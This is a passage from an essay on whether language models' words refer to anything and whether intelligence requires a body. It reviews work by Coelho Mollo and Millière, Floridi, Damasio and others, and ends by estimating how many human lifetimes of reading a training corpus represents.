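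Piantadosi and Hill consider it an empirical question whether text can teach a model these roles. They are optimistic because people's concepts shape what they write, so a model may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, as physicists can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. If they are right, researchers can't determine what a model's words mean just from the fact that it learned only from text. They have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, as some have done for colour words. Piantadosi and Hill also think that models have intentions of a sort, because the states that carry these roles cause the words the models produce.

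The main weakness of the theory is that one set of relations can fit the world in more than one way. Someone who took "left" to mean right and "right" to mean left could accept all the same sentences as everyone else, including that most people write with their right hand, but would reach for the wrong glass when asked for the one on the left. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that any number of networks of concepts are consistent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits the actual world.

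They allow that words like "and" may be exceptions, because their whole meaning plausibly lies in the inferences people draw with them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that even "and" means nothing when a model produces it. That is hard to accept if inferences give "and" its meaning, since models now use it correctly throughout long proofs that no human had found.

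The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport doubts that people get beyond symbols either. In the theory he has defended for decades, which he calls syntactic semantics, a person learns the word "coconut" by connecting it to something else in the head, such as a memory of how coconuts look and taste. The brain contains only the effects that coconuts have on the nerves, so this connection is entirely internal. Rapaport therefore thinks that relations among symbols are enough for meaning and that a computer could have them too. This answers Searle better than it answers Bender and Koller, because a text-only model has no memory of how anything looks or tastes to connect its words to.

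### Borrowing reference from other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words like "coconut" need a connection to the world, but deny that a speaker has to make the connection in person. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding. The word "dog" might connect to actual dogs, to stored sights and sounds of dogs, to other words such as "pet", to an understanding between two speakers about what they are discussing, or to a database of facts about dogs. Only the connection to actual dogs leads out of the circle of representations. A mental picture of a dog is one more representation, and what makes it a picture of a dog would still need explaining. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the problem unsolved but agrees that the connection to actual things is the one that matters.

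They take two conditions for it from standard theories of how minds represent things. First, an internal state has to carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke can't misrepresent fire, and a representation must be capable of being wrong. So they also require that evolution or learning preserved the state because its information was useful. For example, evolution kept some brain cells that respond to edges because detecting edges helps animals to see. When such a cell fires and there is no edge, the signal is a mistake because the cell has failed at its function.

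Language models get their information through people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because the word reached them through a chain of speakers that starts with someone who worked with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in the chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar argument to Mandelkern and Linzen, who compare models with people who can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him.

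The useful history is harder to find because next-token prediction is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for it in later training. When raters prefer true answers to false ones, training strengthens the internal states that help produce true answers. Success then depends, for example, on what uranium is like as well as on which words tend to follow "uranium". In a later Brains Blog post, they add more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow formal domains. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the pieces and affect its next move.

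Raters reward what they believe to be true, or simply what they like, so training might select for states that track the raters' opinions about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state can keep its function despite many errors, as when prey animals repeatedly mistake harmless things for predators. This accounts for raters' honest mistakes but doesn't settle whether the function is to track the truth or to win approval. The problem is smaller when a program's actual behaviour, rather than a rater's opinion, determines the reward.

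Another worry is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak asked in a comment on the post how a language model differs from an industrial controller, since engineers also choose the controller's internal states because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the controller represents something too, because they don't claim that representation requires a mind. They take no position on whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. The achievement is fairly modest, since it lets a model's statement about uranium be true or false of uranium without a reader to interpret it but leaves Searle's question about understanding open.

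In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without having any senses. Such a being could presumably do arithmetic, though it's less clear that it could have much of an idea of red. If pure thinkers are possible, a model's lack of senses isn't enough to prove that it can't think. The argument leaves open whether any model does think.

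### Going round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that text carries a lot of information about the world and that models exploit it well, but they don't think this solves the grounding problem. People connected words with things through their senses, actions and habit of holding each other responsible for what they say. Language models use the results without doing any of this, which Floridi and colleagues call "epistemic parasitism".

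They describe two routes from a question to a claim about the world. In the first, a person consults texts and interprets them. In the second, the person types a prompt, the model returns a string of words, and the person, not the model, interprets the string. Their diagram also has an arrow for experience that runs directly from the person to the world, but no such arrow from the model. They conclude that a model learns only that people call Paris the capital of France, not that it is the capital.

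They reply to Piantadosi and Hill that the roles of human concepts depend on the senses and on social life, so a model that reproduces the relations among concepts has only an imitation of those roles. Against Coelho Mollo and Millière, they argue that any connection between a model's internal states and the world is second-hand.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a text-only model's connection to the world is second-hand, but they use the uranium example to argue that such a connection is enough for people. Their disagreement with Floridi and colleagues is therefore about whether a speaker needs some first-hand connections, and Harnad's zebra example supports Floridi and colleagues on this. A person who has never seen uranium has seen metal and rocks and can explain the new word in terms of those, but a text-only model has no words learned from first-hand experience. Coelho Mollo and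 Millière call this complete dependence on others a substantial difference from living things, but not a reason to deny that models refer. The diagram can't settle the disagreement, because Floridi and colleagues drew it without the arrow.

They also think the missing connection makes hallucinations, the false or unsupported claims that models produce, inevitable. For a question h, they compare the claims in the model's answer with those that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. The model hallucinates if its answer contains anything outside the person's set, so a sound answer satisfies

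$$P_{\mathrm{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\mathrm{human}}(h)$$

One of their examples is an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a refund policy for bereaved passengers that didn't exist. Another is a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that answered a programming question. The answer was correct, but they count it as a failure because nothing in the company's own material supported it. A lack of contact with the world can't explain that failure. It doesn't explain the Air Canada case very well either, since an employee who knew the refund policy would probably have learned it by reading.

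### What training on images changes

Images should help a great deal by Harnad's standard. He suggested that a network could learn which visible features distinguish horses from other things, using their names as feedback, and that other words could build on those names. A model that learns from captioned photographs does something close to this. But Harnad's test required a system to discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to, and he added that passing wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning.

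Coelho Mollo and Millière think images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine millions of people with implants that record everything they sense and do from birth. A network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings, much as a language model predicts the next token. It would associate the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But the network would still be learning from recordings of people's experiences, and would have no more direct contact with a ball than a language model has. They accept that the recordings would carry much more information about the world than text does, and would probably make the network more capable.

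Floridi and colleagues also deny that images supply grounding. They argue that people make photographs, so a model that links "Paris" with a pattern of pixels has linked one human representation with another. They say the same of today's robots, which process digital data from sensors and, in their view, don't experience anything. They consider it contentious whether a much more sophisticated robot could have grounding.

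This standard is hard to apply consistently. Eyes, like cameras, convert light into signals, and Kryszak wondered how the chemistry inside a human skull acquires meaning. If the answer is that people have conscious experience, then the objection is about consciousness, and better cameras or hands won't answer it.

Robots that learn by acting are nevertheless a stronger case than models that learn from photographs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model that only sends commands to a separate robot gains nothing, because the movement doesn't affect what the model's words represent. They are more interested in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, and the robot's bodily position and movements together. Training can then preserve internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. This connects those states to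 cups and tables much more directly than a rater's opinion of a sentence about cups would.

### Whether anyone could notice the difference

Searle designed his Chinese room to give perfect replies, so nobody outside could discover that he understands no Chinese. If language models' words lack meaning only in this sense, no test of the models' abilities will reveal it.

Bender and Koller originally predicted that the octopus would give itself away when asked about something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and they changed the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. But if the octopus never makes a mistake, the thought experiment is essentially the same as the Chinese room.

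The octopus could still fail a different kind of test, in which someone puts a coconut and a melon in front of it and asks for the coconut. Piantadosi and Hill accept that its skill with the word wouldn't help. A text-only model can't take this test, whereas a model that has learned from labelled pictures has a good chance of passing. Learning from images therefore fixes at least one practical consequence of missing reference. Anyone who says that "coconut" is as meaningless to this model as to a text-only one must be talking about something other than the ability to recognise coconuts.

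Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. An ordinary user who accepts an answer without checking it treats the model like a knowledgeable person. An expert who looks for weaknesses will be harder to convince, but neither has to settle what the model's words mean before judging whether it is intelligent. Rapaport thinks that taking a model's output at face value creates the same social and moral problems whether or not its words have meaning. The refund the Air Canada passenger was told about would still not have existed if the chatbot had understood the word "refund" perfectly.

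## Whether intelligence needs a living body

A robot that learned to fetch coconuts would arguably know what "coconut" refers to, but it wouldn't be alive. Some researchers think being alive matters for intelligence. The weaker, developmental claim is that people and animals become intelligent by moving around, handling things and looking after themselves, so machines may have to do something similar. The stronger, constitutive claim is that a body is part of what intelligence is, so a system without one couldn't be intelligent, whatever it could do and however it had learned to do it.

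*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that every human who ever learned language had a body. Concluding that intelligence needs a body also requires an argument about what the body contributed, because all those people had parents too, and that alone doesn't show that intelligence needs parents.

### How a body might shape thought

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers had started in the wrong place by writing programs that reasoned with symbols. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises Brooks's view as being that intelligence emerges when sensors and motors work closely with their surroundings. For example, a robot that can keep looking at a chair can avoid bumping into it without a detailed internal description of the room. Also in 1991, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch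 argued in *The Embodied Mind* that the world an animal deals with depends partly on its body. Colour was one of their main examples, since the colours an animal sees depend on its eyes and nervous system as well as on the light.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson extended this to abstract ideas. People "grasp" an argument, prices "go up" and deadlines "approach". Lakoff and Johnson thought these phrases reveal how people build concepts, basing understanding on handling objects, quantity on watching piles grow, and time on moving through space. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou similarly argued that thinking about a cup partly reactivates the brain states involved in seeing and holding one. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that words such as "grasp" and "run" engage brain circuits for those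 actions. They also think that someone asked "Where is the salt?" at dinner understands the question partly by preparing to pass it.

This evidence doesn't settle what the body contributes. The activity in movement circuits could be part of understanding "grasp", or it could be a side effect, as when the word "lemon" makes someone's mouth water. And if bodily experience did shape the concept of time, the resulting metaphors appear throughout the text that language models learn from, so a model might pick up the structure of the concept without the experience.

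Bakshi thinks that even robots with language models inside them learn in the wrong order. They train on real movements, but only after getting most of their concepts from text and pictures on the internet, whereas children handle things before they can talk. The difference is real, but it is a defect only if concepts learned in that order work less well.

### Bodies that have to stay alive

Kadambi and colleagues, who include the neurologist Antonio Damasio, distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is an organism's sensing and control of its own internal state. An organism keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water balance within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. The researchers argue that signals about these conditions differ from inputs such as sound because an organism that fails to control the conditions dies. A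 thermostat also controls temperature, but failing to do so does not harm it.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, used this contrast to criticise definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because such definitions leave open whose goals they are. A chess program pursues a goal that its programmers chose, and losing a game does it no harm. A living thing has its own goal of staying alive, and on their account feelings are the mental expression of how well that is going. Hunger, for example, both signals that an animal's energy is low and makes food matter to it.

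Kadambi and colleagues suspect that lacking an internal body also makes models less capable. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognise a human figure in a pattern of dots but often failed when they rotated the pattern slightly. But this is a failure of vision in a 2025 model, and better training on images might fix it. They acknowledge that nobody had yet given a multimodal language model anything like biological homeostasis, so nobody had directly tested whether it would help.

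### Gut feelings and the gambling task

The best-known evidence that bodily feelings contribute to intelligence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes them as having average intelligence and memory but making poor decisions in daily life, with little regard for long-term consequences. Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that when an option has turned out badly before, the brain brings back some of the accompanying bodily reaction, such as sweating or a sinking stomach, and this steers the person away. He thought these patients could no longer connect the option with the reaction.

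He and his colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which a player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry losses. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists losses of $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B, and $250 for every ten from C or D. Despite their higher payouts, A and B therefore cost the player $250 per ten cards, while C and D earn $250. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients continued to prefer A and B.

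Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what players knew. They reported that somewhere between the 10th and 50th card, healthy players began to react more strongly before choosing from the bad decks. On average, players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain it by about card 80. The patients never developed the warning reaction. Bechara and colleagues concluded that an unconscious bodily signal guides good choices, and that without it "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

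Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said, because the original questions were vague, such as "Tell me all that you know about what is going on in this game". They asked some players to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. These players knew enough to choose well before the point when the bodily signals had supposedly appeared, so they could have been acting on what they knew. But Maia and McClelland didn't measure skin conductance, so the signals might have come earlier still.

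Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, measured both knowledge of the decks and skin responses in 32 people. Most had usable knowledge after about 40 cards, and before that their skin responses ahead of a choice showed no difference between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney also note that the difference in warning reactions in the 1997 experiment was never statistically significant. The one early bodily difference they found was that people who later showed knowledge of the decks reacted more strongly to losses from the bad ones. The study was small, and other laboratories have reported early warning signals, so it doesn't rule them out, but the 1997 experiment is weaker evidence than people often assume.

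According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, defenders reply that other kinds of data support the hypothesis, and that its critics wrongly assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. That is fair, but a marker that works alongside conscious knowledge is much weaker evidence that knowledge needs a body. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, complained that the hypothesis was never clearly formulated. Its most general version holds that people need bodily states to make any decision at all, and a card game could not establish a claim that broad.

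Damasio's theory also gives the body a smaller role than its name suggests. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that once the brain has learned to associate a situation with a bodily reaction, it can usually rely on that association without producing the reaction again. The body would then matter mainly while the person is learning, which fits the developmental claim better than the constitutive one. In the gambling task, a short program that tried every deck and kept a running average of the results would also soon avoid decks A and B. The task may show how people make good choices, but not that a machine must make them the same way.

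### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio proposed building robots, partly from soft materials, that regulate their own condition as living things do. They thought such machines might acquire an equivalent of feelings, and with it a reason to care about what they do.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a simpler version in software. Their neural network learned to classify pictures of handwritten digits, and the digits it recognized altered its learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 pictures, the network could accept or refuse the effect of the digit it had just classified, which it decided by simulating both choices on recent pictures and comparing the results. Meanwhile, Man and colleagues kept swapping the labels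 of two digits, so that, for example, pictures of 0 were labeled "nine" and pictures of 9 were labeled "zero".

When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating network. With 500 label swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues attribute this to the self-regulating network's vulnerability, because misreading digits may damage its ability to learn.

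Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. They compared the network only with one whose learning rate was fixed and one whose rate drifted randomly. A network that could try higher and lower rates, with no digits involved, might have done just as well. And in the published pseudocode, the network receives the effect of the digit it predicts, so misreading a digit does it no direct harm. The result is good evidence that an adjustable learning rate helps when the rules keep changing, but it provides little evidence about whether having something to lose also helps.

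In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues call an agent mortal if it can end up in a state where it can no longer act or recover, and nobody resets it. Such an agent has to learn which actions are easy to undo, such as taking the lid off a jar, and which aren't, such as smashing the jar. To last a long time, it should keep many options open, which takes causal knowledge that still applies in new situations. Other agents can add to its options or remove them, so it may also have reason to look after those agents.

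Christov-Moore and colleagues offer an argument and a plan for testing it. The step to caring for others is the weakest, because an agent that protects others for their usefulness has less reason to do so once they stop being useful. But they do clarify what kind of body the argument requires. A language model with a backup copy isn't mortal in their sense, while a program that nobody could restore might be, even without flesh. Having something to lose is therefore a different requirement from having a living body.

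### Arguing from the only known examples

Few recent surveys of the field defend the constitutive claim outright, though some come close. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient. They observe that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They also see an evolutionary continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and that of people. In their view, language models may already have "simulated" general intelligence, and embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence.

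Fellous and colleagues tie intelligence to embodiment partly by describing it as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. Something that isn't alive can't reproduce, so this description excludes language models before anyone tests them. Their distinction between simulated and actual intelligence also needs a test, which they don't propose. Their requirement is milder than it sounds, however, because they count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on an environment and keeps an identity over time, so an artificial fish in a simulated pond could qualify.

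Bakshi begins with the constitutive claim that the limits a body imposes are part of intelligence, but later concludes that claiming a disembodied system can't achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". Bakshi ultimately argues that bodily experience provides ways of thinking that training on language alone cannot.

This retreat is sensible, but it fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Bakshi lists embodiment among 23 constraints on general intelligence, and a constraint is supposed to stay on the list only if every general intelligence would have to meet it. Bakshi admits that human intelligence is the only example available, which makes it very hard to tell what general intelligence requires from what merely happens to be true of people.

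### Hawking, the alien and the brain in a vat

Chen and colleagues see the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say people would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, or to a brain in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not make him less intelligent.

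Will Conner objected that Hawking did have a body and acted on his own initiative, with technological help. He also thought the charge of bias was unfair, since many people who care about embodiment call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands them, these people want a system that gets feedback from its environment and adapts to it, and a body is the usual way to do that.

Hawking's history weakens the example further. He grew up able to walk and use his hands, and doctors diagnosed his illness when he was 21. His life is excellent evidence that a person can stay intelligent after losing most movement, but not that someone could become intelligent without ever having moved.

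A brain in a vat that came from an adult has also had a body, and one that grew in the vat while a computer fed it realistic sensations had a simulated body. A brain that grew up with only text coming in would better support Chen and colleagues' argument, but few people have firm intuitions about that case. The alien is a more useful example. Someone who had exchanged brilliant letters with it for years, and then learned that it had no body, would hardly conclude that it had been stupid all along. This counts against the constitutive claim, though imagining such an alien doesn't prove that one could exist.

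Daniel Story argues that Chen and colleagues can't consistently dismiss the tasks that involve moving as an anthropocentric concern, because they define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do. A disembodied alien might be intelligent, but by their definition it wouldn't have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues could answer that movement isn't a cognitive task. The fuller definition quoted by Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, lists mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks as examples, but not motor skill. But Feser complains that they never explain what "cognitive" means, which matters here because some tasks, such as getting a sofa round a bend in the stairs, take both reasoning and movement. Other definitions of AGI disagree about whether motor control counts. Story's objection therefore shows a problem with the wording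 of the definition, which Chen and colleagues could fix by saying which tasks count and why.

Medical cases are better evidence than hypothetical aliens. They show that people can keep their general intelligence after losing most movement or much bodily sensation. People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, are conscious but can move little more than their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this condition by blinking one eyelid. At 19, an Englishman named Ian Waterman lost his sense of touch and proprioception (the sense of where his limbs were) below the neck. He taught himself to move again by watching his limbs.

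Both had had years of ordinary bodily experience, so their cases don't test the developmental claim. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy are a better test. They never walk unaided but usually develop normal intelligence, so a child can learn to think with much less movement than most children have, although these children still see, hear, touch and use their hands. All of these people were alive, so their cases can't test whether intelligence needs life.

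### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves, but deny that the connection has to be physical. They define embodiment as presence in physical space. A program that works on the internet isn't embodied, they argue, because it would behave the same way on any suitable computer. But websites and files respond consistently to what it does, and this can give its symbols meaning.

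One paper compares five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and concludes that a system satisfies all of them if it has four properties: motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. It then argues that none of the four requires a body.

Motivation requires an agent to rank some situations above others. A system that only predicts text has no such ranking, so it has to get its values from outside, for example from people's ratings. Ma and Narayanan consider survival a very difficult goal in a very complicated environment, and think a sufficiently complex digital goal could replace it. In their view, prediction doesn't even need grounding, since language models became good enough at it to pass the Turing test. To understand causality, an agent has to act and see what changes, but a program can do this by running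 code and reading the result. To learn from experience, an agent has to be able to tell good outcomes from bad and get more of the good ones. Programs have learned chess and Go this way, by trial and error, and reached a level far beyond humans.

Ma and Narayanan's main example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money on the internet by a deadline. It could sell bug fixes or small programs, compare what each brings in and do more of whatever pays best. This seemed less far-fetched by the end of 2026, when models such as Astra could do a lot of office work. But Ma and Narayanan give their agent a human assistant who transfers money, verifies its identity and gets past checks for bots. The assistant only follows instructions, but doing so takes eyes, hands and some common sense, so the agent still depends on a human body even though it has none of its own.

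Ma and Narayanan's treatment of survival won't satisfy Man and Damasio either. For Man and Damasio, survival differs from other goals because it is the system's own goal, whereas a program that misses its earnings target keeps running. Ma and Narayanan answer that caring and inventing one's own goals are features of human intelligence rather than of intelligence in general, so an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent. The two sides are mostly disagreeing about what "intelligence" means. An uncaring algorithm that did everything a person can do at a desk would meet several definitions of AGI but still lack what Man and Damasio are looking for.

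The argument is weakest on physical intuition, such as a sense of whether a stack of plates will topple. Ma and Narayanan say that intelligence means mastery of one's own environment, so an agent whose environment is the internet doesn't need physical intuition. That may be true of intelligence in some minimal sense, but AGI is supposed to match people, who use physical intuition all the time. Ma and Narayanan also argue that a system could learn it from recordings, and cite programs that learned some basic physics from images alone. But they concede that this would be extremely inefficient, and that a body "may be the only tractable way" to do it. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. These concessions largely support the developmental claim, though they don't undermine the case against the constitutive claim.

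## How training text compares with human reading

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* that models like GPT-3 might partly make up for lacking a body by reading more. Such a model has never seen a sunrise, but it has read enough about sunrises to describe one persuasively. Ng still thought that a world known only through text was an impoverished one. Although the arithmetic is simple, published estimates of how long a person would need to read as much as a model range from 170,000 to 500,000 years.

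### Working out the reading time

The number of years a person would need to read a training corpus is

$$\text{years} = \frac{T \times w}{r \times m}$$

where T is the number of tokens in the corpus, w is the average number of words per token, r is the reading speed in words per minute, and m is the number of minutes the person reads in a year.

Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, slightly less than the 15.6 trillion that Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, give for Meta's Llama 3. At 0.75 words per token, it contains about 11 trillion words. Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?*, puts the average speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, and a year has 525,600 minutes. Someone who never stopped to eat or sleep would read about 125 million words a year:

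$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{238 \times 525{,}600} \approx 90{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Reading the corpus for eight hours a day would take one person about 270,000 years. Someone who reads for an hour a day for 60 years gets through 313 million words, so covering the corpus would take 36,000 such readers, each reading different text.

The answer is proportional to the first two inputs and inversely proportional to the other two. Each row below changes one input of the eight-hours-a-day example.

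| What changes | Years of reading |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 270,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion | 180,000 |
| 36 trillion tokens | 650,000 |
| 0.9 words per token instead of 0.75 | 320,000 |
| 175 words per minute instead of 238 | 370,000 |
| 300 words per minute | 210,000 |
| One hour a day instead of eight | 2.2 million |
| 24 hours a day | 90,000 |

The number of hours read per day affects the reading time by far the most, and it has nothing to do with the model. A reading time in years means little unless its author also gives that number.

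### How large the corpora are

A person could have read all the text used to train GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. The research group Epoch AI puts it at about a billion words, or 24 years of reading at eight hours a day. GPT-3 came out two years later, and its training text would have taken almost 9,000 years to read at the same pace.

The largest developer-disclosed corpus on Epoch AI's list, which ends in August 2025, is the 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3. The list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this looks like an estimate worked back from the computing power used in training. The list gives only 23 trillion for a smaller version released the same day, and it would be odd for OpenAI to prepare such different amounts of text for two versions of one model.

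Newer models don't always have larger training corpora. Motif 3, a model from August 2026, was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, according to Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, but the largest disclosed corpus on Epoch's list grew only 2.4-fold between April 2024 and April 2025, from Llama 3's to Qwen3's. Developers still have raw material. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, though much of that is spam or repetition.

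The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank pointed out in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that many companies keep the size of their corpora secret. So outsiders can work out how long a person would take to read the training text of Llama 3 or Qwen3, but not that of a model like Astra, which people are more likely to call AGI.

### How fast people read

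Brysbaert's estimate of 238 words per minute for silent non-fiction reading comes from 190 studies with 18,573 participants. People read fiction slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter, and they read aloud more slowly, at 183. Most adults read non-fiction silently at between 175 and 300 words per minute.

Psychologists long gave 300 words per minute as the normal reading speed. Brysbaert traces that number to a few influential researchers, some of whom used short and easy texts. In 1901 Edmund Huey timed 20 university students on single pages of an interesting novel, and they averaged more than 320 words per minute. Miles Tinker later had students read 30-word paragraphs at primary-school level for less than two minutes, and they reached 309. A test that used passages from school and college textbooks, followed by questions, usually gave about 250.

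Even a speed-reader would need 64,000 years to read the 15-trillion-token corpus at eight hours a day. This assumes a speed of 1,000 words per minute, and Brysbaert cites a review which found that nobody can read faster than that without a severe loss of understanding.

If anything, 238 words per minute is too fast, because a training corpus contains a lot of mathematics and computer code, and a model is supposed to learn from the text. The reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed that people slow down to 200 words per minute when studying for a multiple-choice test and to 138 when memorising. At 138, the example would take 465,000 years to read. Carver's figures are only a rough guide, though, because Brysbaert found no evidence that people have separate speeds like these, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it for particular words.

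### Why LeCun's figures differ

The best-known reading-time estimates come from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that the text behind a large model, about 10 trillion tokens, would take 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Le (2025) summarizes LeCun's argument in *Model Distillation* and gives the other inputs as 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute. With these inputs, the formula gives 171,000 years, which is consistent with LeCun's figure.

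LeCun later raised the figure. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that a large model learns from roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take 400,000 years to read. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* repeats both numbers. An English word and the space after it take up about six bytes, so 10<sup>14</sup> bytes is about 17 trillion words. Reading them at LeCun's earlier speed for eight hours a day would take 380,000 years, close to his figure. The Decoder reports a third version, with 30 trillion words and half a million years. At the same pace, 30 trillion words would take about 685,000 years and 30 trillion tokens would take 514,000, so "words" is probably a mistake for "tokens".

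LeCun's estimates therefore tripled mainly because the corpora did. On the podcast he counted two bytes per token, which is enough to store a token's number in a modest vocabulary, but the text itself takes up more than twice that space. The byte count doesn't affect the reading time, but it does affect LeCun's comparison with the data that reaches a four-year-old through the optic nerve.

LeCun's summary also describes 10 trillion tokens as nearly all the good text publicly available on the internet. Qwen3's corpus is 3.6 times as large. Either there was more good text than LeCun thought, or developers have accepted worse text, used private sources or used models to generate more.

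### Mistaking tokens for words

The Decoder's confusion of tokens with words is common. Ng wrote that GPT-3 had trained on 500 billion words, but Frank gives 500 billion as the number of tokens, which is about 375 billion words. Ng's conclusion that a person would need dozens of lifetimes of doing nothing but reading still holds, because 375 billion words at 250 words per minute would take about 2,900 years without a break, or 36 lifetimes of 80 years. Epoch AI's list also seems to mix the two units, since its 370 billion for GPT-3 matches the number of words and its 16 trillion for Llama 3.1 matches the number of tokens.

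*Kids outlearn AI*, an August 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, puts the ratio of the language a model trains on to the language a child gets at 150,000 to one. This ratio divides tokens by words. For example, a model that read 15 trillion tokens and a child who heard 100 million words would produce it. Converting the tokens to words lowers the ratio to about 112,000 to one, whatever the original inputs were.

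The mistake inflates the result by a third, which is worth correcting, but the differences between children are much larger.

### Counting the language people hear

People learn most of their first language by listening, so a comparison based only on reading understates how much language they encounter. Frank estimated upper and lower bounds for all the language a person takes in. Children who are spoken to a lot hear up to about a million words a month, and those who hear little speech may hear about 100,000. For the upper bound at age 20, Frank added 10 to 15 years of reading, with two or three 100,000-word books a week for much of that time. The table compares these estimates with the 11 trillion words in the worked example.

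| Person | Words heard and read | How many times larger the corpus is |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk | 6 million | 1.9 million |
| Five-year-old, a lot of talk | 60 million | 190,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, little talk and reading | 30 million | 380,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, a lot of talk and reading | 400 million | 28,000 |

In 2023, Frank estimated that large language models are trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as a person takes in. Training corpora have since grown roughly tenfold, while the speed at which people talk and read has not increased.

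These numbers are rough extrapolations from samples of family life. In an earlier estimate on the blog Babies Learning Language, Frank assumed less reading and got 300 million words for the well-read 20-year-old. No reasonable adjustment would close the gap, though. *AI Learning Efficiency* makes a deliberately unrealistic estimate in which a child hears 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, for four years. The total is 105 million words, about twice Frank's upper bound for that age, and the training corpus is still more than 100,000 times larger.

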